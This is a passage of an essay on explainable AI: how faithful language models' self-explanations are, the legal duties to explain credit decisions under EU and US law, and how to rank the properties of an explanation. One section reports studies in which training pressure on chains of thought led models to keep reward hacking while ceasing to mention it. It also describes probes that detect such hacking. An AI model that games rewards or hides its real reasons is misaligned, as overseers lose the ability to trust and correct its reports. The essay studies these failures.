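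Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of questions. Six of the seven data sets covered subjects such as diabetes, income and employees leaving their jobs, and the seventh contained moral dilemmas about who should die in a car accident. They averaged the results over five predictors. Every model's explanations helped the predictors, with gains of 11% to 37%. In absolute terms, accuracy rose by about 4 to 11 percentage points. The result also held when the predictors read chains of thought instead of the explanations written for users.

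To test whether any sensible explanation would help, even from someone who knew nothing about the model, the researchers also gave the predictors explanations written by other models that had chosen the same answer. The models' explanations of themselves helped more, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that the models have some information about themselves that an outsider can't get from the answer alone.

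Even so, the best explanations corrected only about a third of the predictors' mistakes. Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, were "highly misleading", meaning all five predictors got the second answer wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let a car continue and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. It let the car continue and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved and killed the men.

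That example, which looks like a concealed preference about gender, isn't typical. In the income questions, misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as likely when the two people differed in education, and no more likely than usual when they differed in sex or race. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mainly have trouble describing how they use the features that matter most. They also found no consistent improvement with size among the leading companies' models.

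The study has two other limits. First, the predictors were language models, so it doesn't establish that people would benefit. Hase and Bansal found few clear benefits when they ran similar tests with people using older explanation methods. Second, all the questions had two possible answers and a handful of features, much like the loan table. It is still unknown whether a model's explanation of a long report it wrote would help anyone predict its next one.

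### Why both results can be true

The hint experiment and the prediction experiment measure different things. Suppose a loan officer has left a note in the applicant's file saying "I would refuse this one", and the language model refuses because of the note. Its explanation lists the missed payment, the high debt and the short time in the job. That explanation may help predict the model's decisions on other applicants, whose files contain no note, and so have a high simulatability gain. But it would fail Anthropic's test because it omits the note, which decided this case.

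The sum of 36 and 59 shows another way for an explanation to be useful but false. Someone who believed that the model carries the 1 would correctly predict its answer to almost any simple sum. The explanation matches the model's outputs but not its process, like a rule that describes both of the lender's programs although only one of them works that way. Mayne and colleagues' measure can't detect this mismatch. Matching the outputs may be enough for the refused applicant, but not for a developer who wants to know whether the method will still work on unusual inputs.

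Models may also be able to describe only some of their processing. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a feed of Anthropic's interpretability research, summarises a July 2026 paper in which researchers found that Claude has a small, privileged set of internal representations that it can report on and reason with, and a much larger amount of automatic processing. That would fit both results if the reasons a model gives for a diagnosis tend to belong to the small set and its method of adding two numbers doesn't.

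### What happens when training puts pressure on the reasoning

Training can also change the fidelity of a chain of thought if it puts pressure on what the model writes there as well as on what it does. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates this effect from a small training run that was not part of any production model, and Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Google looked for reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training without doing the task properly.

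During training, signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. The share of hacks it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs are a fair measure of the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning. The pressure is therefore the likely cause, although this compares only two runs. The OpenAI study had a similar result in 2025. When researchers penalised a model for discussing hacks in its reasoning, it stopped discussing them but continued to use them, though less often.

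These findings count against trying to improve a model's explanations by training it to stop giving unwelcome reasons. If a lender did this with its language model, the letters would soon look more acceptable, but the decisions might not change at all. Correcting the decisions and leaving the reasoning alone would be safer. Google's comparison run suggests that this keeps the reasoning as informative as it was, but not that it makes the reasoning complete.

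Methods that read a model's activations could help catch what its reasoning leaves out. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking. The company built probes, simple classifiers that read activations, to detect the signal while the model is running. Such a probe explains very little, since it gives a warning without a reason, but it doesn't depend on the model mentioning what it did. Developers would have to be careful about using its warnings as a penalty in training, because a model might learn to hack in ways the probe doesn't detect.

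## What the law requires of an explanation

The law partly determines what a lender's refusal letter must contain, whether the lender uses a scorecard or a language model. European and US law require different subsets of the four properties, so a letter that meets one legal standard might not meet the other.

### A phone contract worth €10 a month

On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, ruled that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to an explanation when a company makes a significant decision about them by automated means alone. The court based this right on the regulation's requirement to provide "meaningful information".

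The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* case (2025) began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to explain the logic of the assessment to CK. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected anything it had not already told her. It had given her a score and said that certain socio-demographic data received "equal weighting". In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that this was not enough for her to understand how the company had reached the score.

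That ruling was final, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce it, decided that the company had already complied. CK challenged this in a Vienna court, which appointed an expert to work out what the company had to disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges of data that earned the same value. So that CK could check the answers, the expert also wanted the scores that the company had produced with the same formula in the six months before and after hers.

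The information CK had received showed that her credit standing was very good, but the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month. The Vienna court asked the CJEU how much the company had to explain.

The phone operator had refused the contract, but CK could demand an explanation from the credit agency because of an earlier CJEU ruling on the German agency SCHUFA. According to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, that ruling means a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it.

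### What the court asked for

The court compared translations of the GDPR. Where the English text uses "meaningful", the Dutch and Portuguese texts use words for "useful", the Romanian uses a word for "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish emphasise importance. The court treated these meanings as complementary. It concluded that a company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form.

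This wording covers three of the four properties fairly directly, since "actually applied" requires fidelity, "concise" requires simplicity and "intelligible" requires comprehensibility. The fourth, actionability, comes from the purpose of the right to an explanation. The GDPR lets people contest automated decisions, and the court reasoned that they can't do so effectively unless they understand the reasons for them. The CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says the explanation must enable the person to "understand and challenge" the decision. This is a narrower aim than recourse, because someone can challenge a decision without learning how to get a better one.

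The purpose also explains why the court held that neither handing over the algorithm nor describing every step of the calculation is a concise and intelligible enough explanation, although either could have perfect fidelity. A company also cannot use the complexity of its system as an excuse for not explaining it.

The court suggested that the Vienna judges could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. This leaves some doubt about fidelity, because the lender's two programs would produce identical counterfactuals even though they apply different procedures, one looking up a row and the other stopping at a missed payment. A company that sends only a counterfactual is therefore taking a risk.

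Two of the lender's four candidate letters look inadequate under this judgment. "We refused your application because you missed a payment" omits the applicant's debt and time in the job, which the lender also used. The letter advising them to reduce their debt and wait for the missed payment to drop off their record also omits their time in the job. The letter that states both grounds for refusal and all three facts fits the judgment best. The eight-row table might also pass because it is simple, but a table for a real credit model would not.

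The CJEU held that a company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. It also held that the GDPR does not allow Austrian law to exclude access as a rule whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The company in this case also has to explain why the result it reported to CK differed from the one behind the refusal.

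### The right to explanation in the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with the latest changes marked, shows the article's text unchanged. It covers people who meet these conditions:

- An organisation made a decision about them on the basis of the output of a high-risk AI system listed in the Act's Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure.
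- The decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way.
- They consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets people affected by certain decisions ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR's rule, it also applies when a person makes the final decision using the system's output. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for Article 86, argues that the explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively.

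Annex III includes systems for hiring and for assessing creditworthiness. But Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, and Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, concludes that the article therefore does not apply to credit scoring. Credit scoring instead falls under the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive. When a credit assessment involves automated processing of borrowers' data, the directive entitles them to a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic of the processing and its effect on the decision. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), the directive has applied since 20 November 2026 and also lets borrowers ask for a review.

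In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moves the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Formally, Article 86 already applies, since it is in a different chapter and the amendment does not mention it. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes that provisions without a date of their own kept the general starting date of 2 August 2026.

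In practice, the Article 86 right to an explanation probably gives people very little before December 2027. It covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also says that the right's practical reach follows the new timetable. The postponement also covers developers' duty to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output, so an organisation that bought its system may not have the information it needs to explain a decision.

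Some people may have to wait much longer for the Act's right to an explanation. Under the amended transition rule, the Act will apply to high-risk systems already on the market before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A company that keeps using hiring software from 2026 without significant design changes could turn down applicants in 2028 without owing them an explanation under Article 86, though the GDPR might still require one. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

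### Principal reasons in the United States

US law has required lenders to explain refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an application must give the applicant the "principal reasons". Shanklin and colleagues explain that, under the official interpretation of Regulation B, these reasons must accurately describe factors the lender "actually considered or scored", and the lender may not omit any factor that was a principal reason.

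The interpretation sets a lower standard of comprehensibility than European law, since the lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Short time in current job" could be an acceptable reason even if the applicant does not know how long would have been enough.

In 2022 the regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, stated in a circular that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to decisions made by complex algorithms. In 2025 it withdrew that circular and a related one from 2023, along with much of its other guidance. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the withdrawal did not affect the statute or the official interpretation. A final rule in April 2026 removed Regulation B's "effects test", which concerned practices that disadvantage a protected group even without intent, but kept the notice requirements and the ban on treating applicants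 differently because of a protected characteristic. A lender that uses a black-box model must therefore still give applicants accurate reasons.

### One bank's way of choosing the reasons

The official interpretation does not prescribe a method for choosing the principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues examined a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed, and for which the bank later filed a patent application. It works like this:

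1. Group related inputs into factors that the lender can name to an applicant, such as credit history.
2. Choose an approved profile as the reference.
3. Use Shapley values, as SHAP does, to divide the difference between the two scores among the factors.
4. Name the factors with the largest shares in the notice.

The choice of reference can change the reasons. The table shows the results for the refused applicant if the notice has room for two reasons. (The bank's procedure uses the log-odds, a rescaled version of the default probability. We use the refusal scores directly, which gives the same rankings here.)

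| Approved reference | Share of M | Share of D | Share of S | Reasons in the notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three (score 0.10) | 0.242 | 0.267 | 0.292 | S and D |
| D only (score 0.30) | 0.150 | 0 | 0.450 | S and M |
| S only (score 0.30) | 0.175 | 0.425 | 0 | D and M |

With the spotless reference, the notice leaves out the missed payment. An applicant who then reduced their debt and stayed in their job would score 0.50, and the lender would refuse again. With either of the other references, fixing the two named problems lowers the score to 0.30, which is low enough for approval.

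Shanklin and colleagues argue that the law supports a reference close to the approval threshold. A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, and is also meant to show applicants where they fell short. One of the official interpretation's example methods compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, but its researchers illustrated the procedure with a profile at the favourable 75th percentile on every input. References equally close to the threshold can still lead to different notices, as the last two rows of the table show.

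The law leaves open what to do when factors act together. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and high use of available credit raise the log-odds by 4, but only when both are present. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The procedure splits the joint effect equally, giving 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice that lists two reasons names the late payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either unnamed factor would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either named one. If the figure for credit use were a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

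Ranking factors by the effect of removing each one alone would solve that problem, but it has the same weakness as comprehensiveness and would credit neither of two factors when either is enough for the penalty. The bank can argue that dividing joint effects avoids counting the same effect twice. But the official interpretation doesn't define principal reasons as the factors with the largest shares, so the bank still has to justify ranking factors by share.

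### Explanations that comply but do not help

Several papers from 2026 argue that a company can give a technically correct explanation without helping the person who receives it. Górski calls this a "regulatory fiction", meaning formal compliance with no real effect. Consumers may get too little information, such as a statement that the lender used AI, or too much, such as formulas and weights with no explanation of how they apply to their case.

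Górski's remedy uses a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone reached a conclusion and what justifies it. Technical methods address how a decision was reached, but a refused applicant also needs to know what justifies it, so Górski reads the right to explanation as including a legal justification. The Consumer Credit Directive, for instance, requires lenders to base assessments on relevant and accurate financial information that is necessary and proportionate to the loan. To justify its refusal under the directive, the hypothetical lender would have to explain why high debt and a short time in the job are so much worse together, which the loan table doesn't show.

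A justification would give applicants something to contest. But a lender could write a plausible justification that lacks fidelity, because its model reached the decision on other grounds. Górski wants the justification in addition to the technical explanation, and it is safe only if the lender provides both.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that common explanation methods, including counterfactual explanations and LIME, are of limited use for contesting a decision. These methods describe what the model does, but a person contesting a decision has to show that something went wrong. The paper focuses on evidence that should change the decision by the decision-maker's own standards, such as an incorrect entry in a loan applicant's file whose correction would reverse the result. A counterfactual can show the applicant which entries to check,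 but not what the lender has recorded in them.

*Beyond Explanation* (2026) describes an applicant who is given the reason "insufficient credit history". This explanation complies with the law, but the applicant can't check whether it is accurate or whether the lender treated similar applicants the same way. According to the paper, contesting a decision also requires access to evidence, clear standards, somewhere to bring the challenge and an effective remedy.

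CK's case supports these critics, because she had no means of checking an explanation that the Vienna court thought was contrary to the facts. But European law already gives people some of the missing evidence. The CJEU pointed out that a separate part of the right of access lets them see the data a company holds about them and check that it is correct. Comparing themselves with other applicants is harder, because that involves other people's data.

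### What regulators and courts can use

One reply to the critics is that a credit notice may benefit applicants even when it tells them nothing useful, because the duty to write it may make the lender more careful. Congress wanted the notices partly because it thought lenders who must state their reasons would be less likely to discriminate. As Shanklin and colleagues point out, this depends on the fidelity of the stated reasons, because a lender that discriminates could otherwise list a harmless one. They cite the theory from the law's legislative history, which is evidence of what Congress intended but not of how lenders behave.

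Regulators and courts can also use material that would be useless in a letter to an applicant. The formula was too complex to count as an explanation for CK, but the expert listed it because it would help someone with the right training check the company's account. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act lets public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination, request documentation through the authorities that supervise AI systems. With records of many applicants, such a body could find patterns that are not visible in a single refusal.

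This is a good reason to make companies keep and disclose detailed technical records. It is a weaker reason to send people letters they can't use, since the company could give the regulator the records and the applicant a clearer explanation. Official checks can also be slow. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling that CK had not received a proper explanation and the CJEU's judgment on what one should contain.

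## How the properties conflict and who should set the priorities

A lender can avoid some conflicts by giving its regulator full records and its applicants short letters. But it still has to decide how much detail to leave out to keep each letter short, and whether to use the space for reasons or advice. Researchers disagree about how to make such choices. Some work from a fixed list of properties, some start with the properties that others depend on, and some set priorities according to the explanation's purpose. A few doubt that explanation is the right goal.

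### Lists of required properties

Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, proposed four principles for any AI system that people intend or require to be explainable:

- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes, whatever their quality.
- Meaningful: the intended recipients can understand the explanation.
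- Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output, or the system's process.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only in the conditions its designers intended, and only when its confidence in the output is high enough.

"Meaningful" is close to comprehensibility, and "explanation accuracy" to fidelity. Knowledge limits are a property of the system more than of its explanations. For example, a bird-identification program given a picture of an apple should report that it found no bird. Similarly, if a lender's past borrowers were all employees, its model should flag a self-employed applicant instead of scoring them.

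*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) collects twelve properties from earlier work on what makes a good explanation. The first six concern the explanation's content, the next three its presentation, and the last three its user.

| Property | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Correctness | The explanation is true to the model (fidelity) |
| Completeness | It covers all of the model's behaviour |
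| Consistency | Identical inputs get identical explanations |
| Continuity | Similar inputs get similar explanations |
| Contrastivity | It answers "why not?" and "what if?" questions |
| Covariate complexity | People can understand its terms and how they interact |
| Compactness | It is short |
| Composition | Its format and organisation make it clear |
| Confidence | It states how certain the output or the explanation is |
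| Context | It suits the user's needs and expertise |
| Coherence | It agrees with what people already know and believe (plausibility) |
| Controllability | The user can interact with it or influence it |

Actionability is not on the list, although context covers part of it. Continuity is the property that other researchers call stability or robustness.

Correctness and completeness are easy to confuse. *Towards a Comprehensive Human-Centred Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI* (2023) compares them to precision and recall. Precision is the share of search results that are relevant, and recall is the share of all relevant items that the search finds. The lender's model uses three facts. A letter that mentions only the missed payment has a correctness of 1/1, because the model did use that fact, and a completeness of 1/3. A letter that lists all three facts and the applicant's postcode,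 which the model never sees, has a correctness of 3/4 and a completeness of 3/3.

A list like this is useful as a reminder of what to check. Nauta and colleagues reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method. A third of them evaluated the method only by showing examples, and a fifth tested it on users. A few well-chosen examples may show that explanations look plausible but can't show whether a method is stable or complete.

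A list of properties is limited because it doesn't rank them. Nauta and colleagues hope that developers will build measures of explanation quality into the training of models. But training requires combining those measures into a single score, so someone has to decide how much added completeness justifies an extra line of text, just as the user of LIME has to choose how short an explanation should be. Phillips and colleagues acknowledge that a detailed explanation may be useless to some audiences even if it is accurate, and that simplifying it for clarity may leave it incomplete. They let the context determine the balance.

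### Which conflicts are unavoidable

Some conflicts are harder to escape than others. The table below sorts them into three kinds:

- A conflict is logical if, for some models, no explanation could fully have both properties, whoever reads it and however much work goes into it.
- It is empirical if it depends on how people respond to explanations.
- It is a matter of cost if someone could remove it with more work, such as writing a second explanation or paying an independent checker.

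| Properties in conflict | Example | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness and simplicity | One condition matches seven of the lender's eight decisions, and it takes three to match them all | Logical |
| Consistency and fidelity to the process | Two programs make the same decisions in different ways, so one explanation can't describe how both work | Logical |
| Stability and fidelity to the process | A program refuses two similar applicants for different reasons | Logical |
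| Fidelity and plausibility | "There was snow in the background" is a true account of why a model saw a wolf, but sounds wrong | Empirical |
| Simplicity and comprehensibility | Naming a combination of facts shortens a rule but slows readers down | Empirical |
| Completeness and comprehensibility | A doctor may not be able to use all the evidence during an appointment | Empirical |
| Comprehensibility and actionability | People who could see a pricing formula were worse at correcting its large mistake | Empirical |
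| Fidelity and actionability | The facts that counted most may be impossible to change, so the applicant needs reasons and separate advice | Cost |
| Completeness and secrecy | Many explanations together can reveal a private model, unless only a regulator sees them all | Cost |
| Actionability and privacy | Advice that suits one person's life requires private information, unless applicants can explore the options themselves | Cost |

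The conflict over consistency comes from a strong version of that property. For methods that look only at inputs and outputs, Nauta and colleagues take consistency to mean that two models with the same outputs should always get the same explanations. Such explanations can't describe how the lender's two possible programs differ.

The program that stops as soon as it finds a missed payment also shows how stability can conflict with faithfulness. It refuses the applicant with a missed payment, high debt and a short time in the job because of the missed payment alone. It refuses someone with only high debt and a short time in the job because of that combination. The two applicants differ in one fact and get the same decision, but for entirely different reasons. A method that gave them similar explanations would be more stable but less faithful to the program.

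The empirical conflicts might disappear with a different reader or a better layout. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) quotes a study that recommended showing the full evidence only if the user wants it, because that evidence is more useful for reviewing a decision afterwards than for making one. The review also describes a study in which poor contrastivity led to poor understanding, so some properties support each other.

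A company may claim that two properties are incompatible when providing both is only difficult or expensive. For example, it may say that it can't explain a refusal without giving away its model. Phillips and colleagues take that risk seriously, but it justifies controlling who sees what, as the EU's highest court did with trade secrets, rather than refusing to explain anything.

### Fidelity as the foundation

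Another way to set priorities is to find out which properties depend on others. Zhang, Wang and Hermanns (2026), in *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI*, object to treating all the properties as independent and equally important. They argue that goals such as trust and accountability rest on more basic properties, such as fidelity and robustness. To work out the order, they classify each property on three axes:

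- Target: what or who has to have the property. It can be the AI system, the explanation method, the explanation itself, the people involved or an institution. Fairness, for instance, is mainly a property of the system, so a better explanation can't make an unfair model fair.
- Functional role: why people want the property. They may want to gain knowledge, guide action, prevent harm, improve users' experience, or support a moral or legal justification.
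- Mode of justification: what the demand for the property rests on. It can be a measurable fact, usefulness for some other goal, an ethical commitment, or a higher-level norm that governs the other demands, such as a legal requirement.

In one of their two worked cases, a person oversees an AI system to prevent harm. A credit officer who can overrule the lender's model has a job of this kind. The analysis has three steps:

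1. Start from the final goals, which are responsibility and good performance, and work backwards. Overseers can be responsible only if they know enough about the decision, can change the outcome, have control over their own actions and have suitable intentions. To support this, explanations have to be understandable, suited to the context, actionable and quick to use. Those properties in turn depend on more basic ones, including fidelity.
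2. Ask which properties researchers can already define, express formally, build and measure. Zhang and colleagues think they can do this for fidelity, robustness, simplicity and actionability. Understandability and effectiveness still lack precise definitions. Chronology, a preference for more recent causes, has a definition but requires causal information that most explanation methods don't use.
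3. Turn the gaps into research tasks. One of the six tasks is to make different methods work together, because most of the properties in this case rely on feature attributions, while explanations based on concepts are better suited to actionability.

The credit officer's job shows why the order is plausible. Suppose the officer reads that the applicant was refused because of a missed payment, finds that the bank caused the delay, and approves the loan. The explanation was clear and the officer acted on it, but the applicant's score without the missed payment is 0.85, still well above the threshold for refusal. The officer may have had good reasons to approve the loan anyway, but didn't know that the applicant's other data was enough for a refusal.

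Other parts of the order are less convincing. In the same case, Zhang and colleagues make the robustness of the AI system depend on the robustness of its explanations. But a model can cope with small changes in its input whether or not anybody explains the model. They may mean that people need stable explanations to check the model's robustness, but people can also test that robustness directly.

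People often trust explanations that are merely plausible, so only justified trust could depend on fidelity. Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, points out that trust also depends on people's goals, resources and willingness to take risks, so two people with the same information may make different decisions.

An explanation meant only for recourse needs very little fidelity. The advice "Bring your debt down, and apply again once the missed payment is no longer on your record" relies on one row of the loan table, which gives a score of 0.30 to someone who has been in the job a short time. The applicant can follow this advice successfully without learning anything about the other seven rows or how the program works.

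If the lender makes the kind of promise that Wachter and colleagues proposed, the advice doesn't have to match the retrained model. Without a promise, the applicant could waste two years waiting because of wrong advice. Recourse therefore usually depends on fidelity, but the advice only has to be faithful to the model on the points the applicant will rely on, and a commitment from the lender can sometimes replace fidelity.

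Moshkovitz and colleagues claim more cautiously that fidelity is necessary "in most cases" and that the other properties an explanation needs depend on its use. Zerilli, by contrast, defends explanations that put interpretability ahead of completeness and even realism. Zhang and colleagues present their order as one of several that could be valid. They based it on the literature and their judgement, and have not tested it empirically.

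### Letting the purpose decide

If the necessary amount of fidelity depends on what people will do with an explanation, it makes sense to start from what they want. Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, searched more than 100 publications and found 29 things that people hope explanations will help them achieve. They assigned these to five groups, which are easy to identify at the lender:

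- Users, such as credit officers, want a system that is easy to use and want to know how far to trust it.
- Developers want to check that the model works as intended, and to improve it.
- Affected parties, such as applicants, want fair and ethical decisions.
- Deployers, such as the managers who chose the model, want people to accept it and want it to comply with the law.
- Regulators want trustworthy systems and a way to determine who is accountable for mistakes.

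In Langer and colleagues' model, an explanation method provides information, the information improves someone's understanding, and the understanding helps that person get what they want. When an explanation fails, the information may have been wrong, the person may not have understood it, or an explanation may not have been what the person needed. Langer and colleagues also distinguish between knowing whether a system is fair and the system being fair. Explanations can help people know whether a system is fair, but somebody still has to change an unfair system to make it fair.

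The catalogue is a good starting point for deciding whom to ask, but it is weak evidence of what each group wants. Most of the publications claimed that explanations would help without testing the claim. When a publication didn't name a group, Langer and colleagues mostly relied on common sense to choose one.

Páez gives a philosophical reason for setting the priorities according to an explanation's purpose. A subway map distorts the distances between stations and the positions of the tunnels, but it has to show the right lines, stations and intersections. It is accurate enough for a passenger changing trains, though it would mislead someone planning to walk. Páez thinks a simplified model of a black box should similarly fit the black box well enough for its purpose, come with enough information about its limits, and be understandable to its intended users in the time they have.

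Urgency can almost completely determine which property takes priority. Phillips and colleagues give the example of the US National Weather Service's alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!" It doesn't explain why forecasters issued the warning, so it might score badly for accuracy, but a longer message could delay people who need to take shelter. An engineer debugging the warning system would need the details the alert leaves out.

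This approach also limits how much has to be explained. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote argues that opacity in medical AI is a problem to the extent that it could undermine efforts to ensure that a model works beyond the cases it was developed on and to help doctors make good decisions with it. A hospital that accepts this view doesn't need to explain every calculation.

But the organisation choosing the purpose may be the one that others want to hold to account. If the lender's managers decide that a refusal letter should make applicants accept the result, the best letter will be short, polite and plausible. If they decide that it should give applicants recourse, they can still leave out a reason that would expose discrimination. Both letters could do well in tests designed for their stated purpose. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes accountability from simply providing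 information, because accountability requires a rationale that other people can question and challenge.

Langer and colleagues partly address this by asking whether each wish is morally and legally justified. In their example, job applicants want to know why they scored badly on a test. A full explanation might let future applicants game the test, so the employer may have a good reason not to give one. But the lender could make the same objection to disclosing almost any fact in its model, and its managers shouldn't be the only people who decide whether the concern is genuine.

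### Testing instead of explaining

Even when everyone agrees on a purpose, explanation may not be the best way to achieve it. Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, argues that researchers have mistaken a means for an end. People usually want an interpretable model because they want something else, such as justified decisions or freedom from discrimination. Insisting on interpretability restricts the search for solutions by "characterizing one possible solution as the problem itself".

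For example, the lender could check for discrimination without explaining any individual decision. It could run its model on past borrowers whose outcomes it knows and compare how often the model refuses women and men who repaid. ProPublica's study of COMPAS used a similar comparison.

Krishnan also thinks that "interpretability," as applied to algorithms, is too vague for anyone to tell whether a technical feature provides it. One source of confusion is the difference between causes and justifications. As Pedeferri's 2021 summary of *Against Interpretability* explains, tracing a path through a neural network is like answering "Why did you say that?" with a description of your neurons. The description may be true, but it doesn't show that the answer was reasonable. *Justifiability and AI* also argues that the goal should instead be AI whose decisions people can justify.

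The main reply is that tests can reveal a failure without revealing its cause. Suppose the lender finds that its model would have refused reliable borrowers under 30 far more often than reliable borrowers over 30. To fix this, the lender has to know which features are responsible. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* describes how a developer can use explanation methods to find features that add little to the model's predictions but a lot to the gap between groups. The developer removes those features and tries other useful ones that add less to the gap. For this lender, an obvious feature to check would be time in the job, since younger people have had less time to build up a long employment record.

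Krishnan's supporters could answer that the lender can find the source by removing one feature at a time and running the comparison again. This makes the disagreement smaller than it looks, because methods such as LIME and SHAP also summarise many runs of a model. Such testing is easy with three features, but with hundreds the lender can't try every combination, and a good explanation helps it choose what to test first.

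*Machine learning in medicine* gives an example that supports both sides. Obermeyer and colleagues showed that a private health insurance algorithm, applied to millions of Americans every year, was biased against Black people. They did this with large, detailed data sets and without seeing how the algorithm worked. The article argues that seeing its reasoning would have made their work considerably easier. An applicant or a small charity is unlikely to have that kind of data.

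Tests on groups also do little to help an individual applicant whose file contains an error, such as someone else's missed payment. The lender's model could pass every test for accuracy and discrimination, and the applicant would still not know which entry to check.

Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, call Krishnan's conclusion "too quick". They suggest that interpretability may be valuable in itself, or may be a useful means to many ends, as money is. The comparison with money is the better argument, because people save money partly for needs they can't predict. Similarly, an explanation may reveal a problem that nobody thought to test for, such as a classifier's reliance on message headers.

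Anyone who demands an explanation should first say what it is for and compare it with other ways of achieving the same purpose. This point holds even if the case for abandoning interpretability isn't decisive, and Krishnan doesn't claim that it is.

### Who should choose

Developers who use explanations to debug a model can reasonably set their own priorities, since they will soon notice if an explanation doesn't help. A lender writing to people it has refused a loan has less reason to notice, and may even benefit from a letter that leaves them satisfied but unable to challenge the decision. Somebody else should therefore decide what the letter must at least achieve, and the lender should be free to choose the wording and format.

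Lawmakers and courts have started to set these priorities. Under European law, the purpose of explaining a decision is to let people challenge it, so a letter cannot offer only advice. Lawmakers and courts are especially needed to settle the logical conflicts, because no experiment can determine how much completeness an applicant should give up for brevity. Experiments can help with the empirical conflicts if the participants resemble the people who will receive the letters. For conflicts of cost, the lender should have to show what the extra work would cost before it leaves anything out.

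Applicants should have a say as well, because they know what they would do with an explanation. They won't all agree. Someone who suspects an error needs the lender's data and reasons, while someone who accepts the decision may only want advice. A lender can serve both by giving a short summary and letting people choose what to read next. But it shouldn't make them ask for the main reasons, since they may not know there is anything to question.

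Outside authorities can also choose priorities badly. The US rules on refusal notices, for example, allow notices that are accurate but not very useful. But those rules are public, so applicants, lenders and researchers can argue for changing them. That is much harder when a company sets the priorities privately and sends out only the finished letter.
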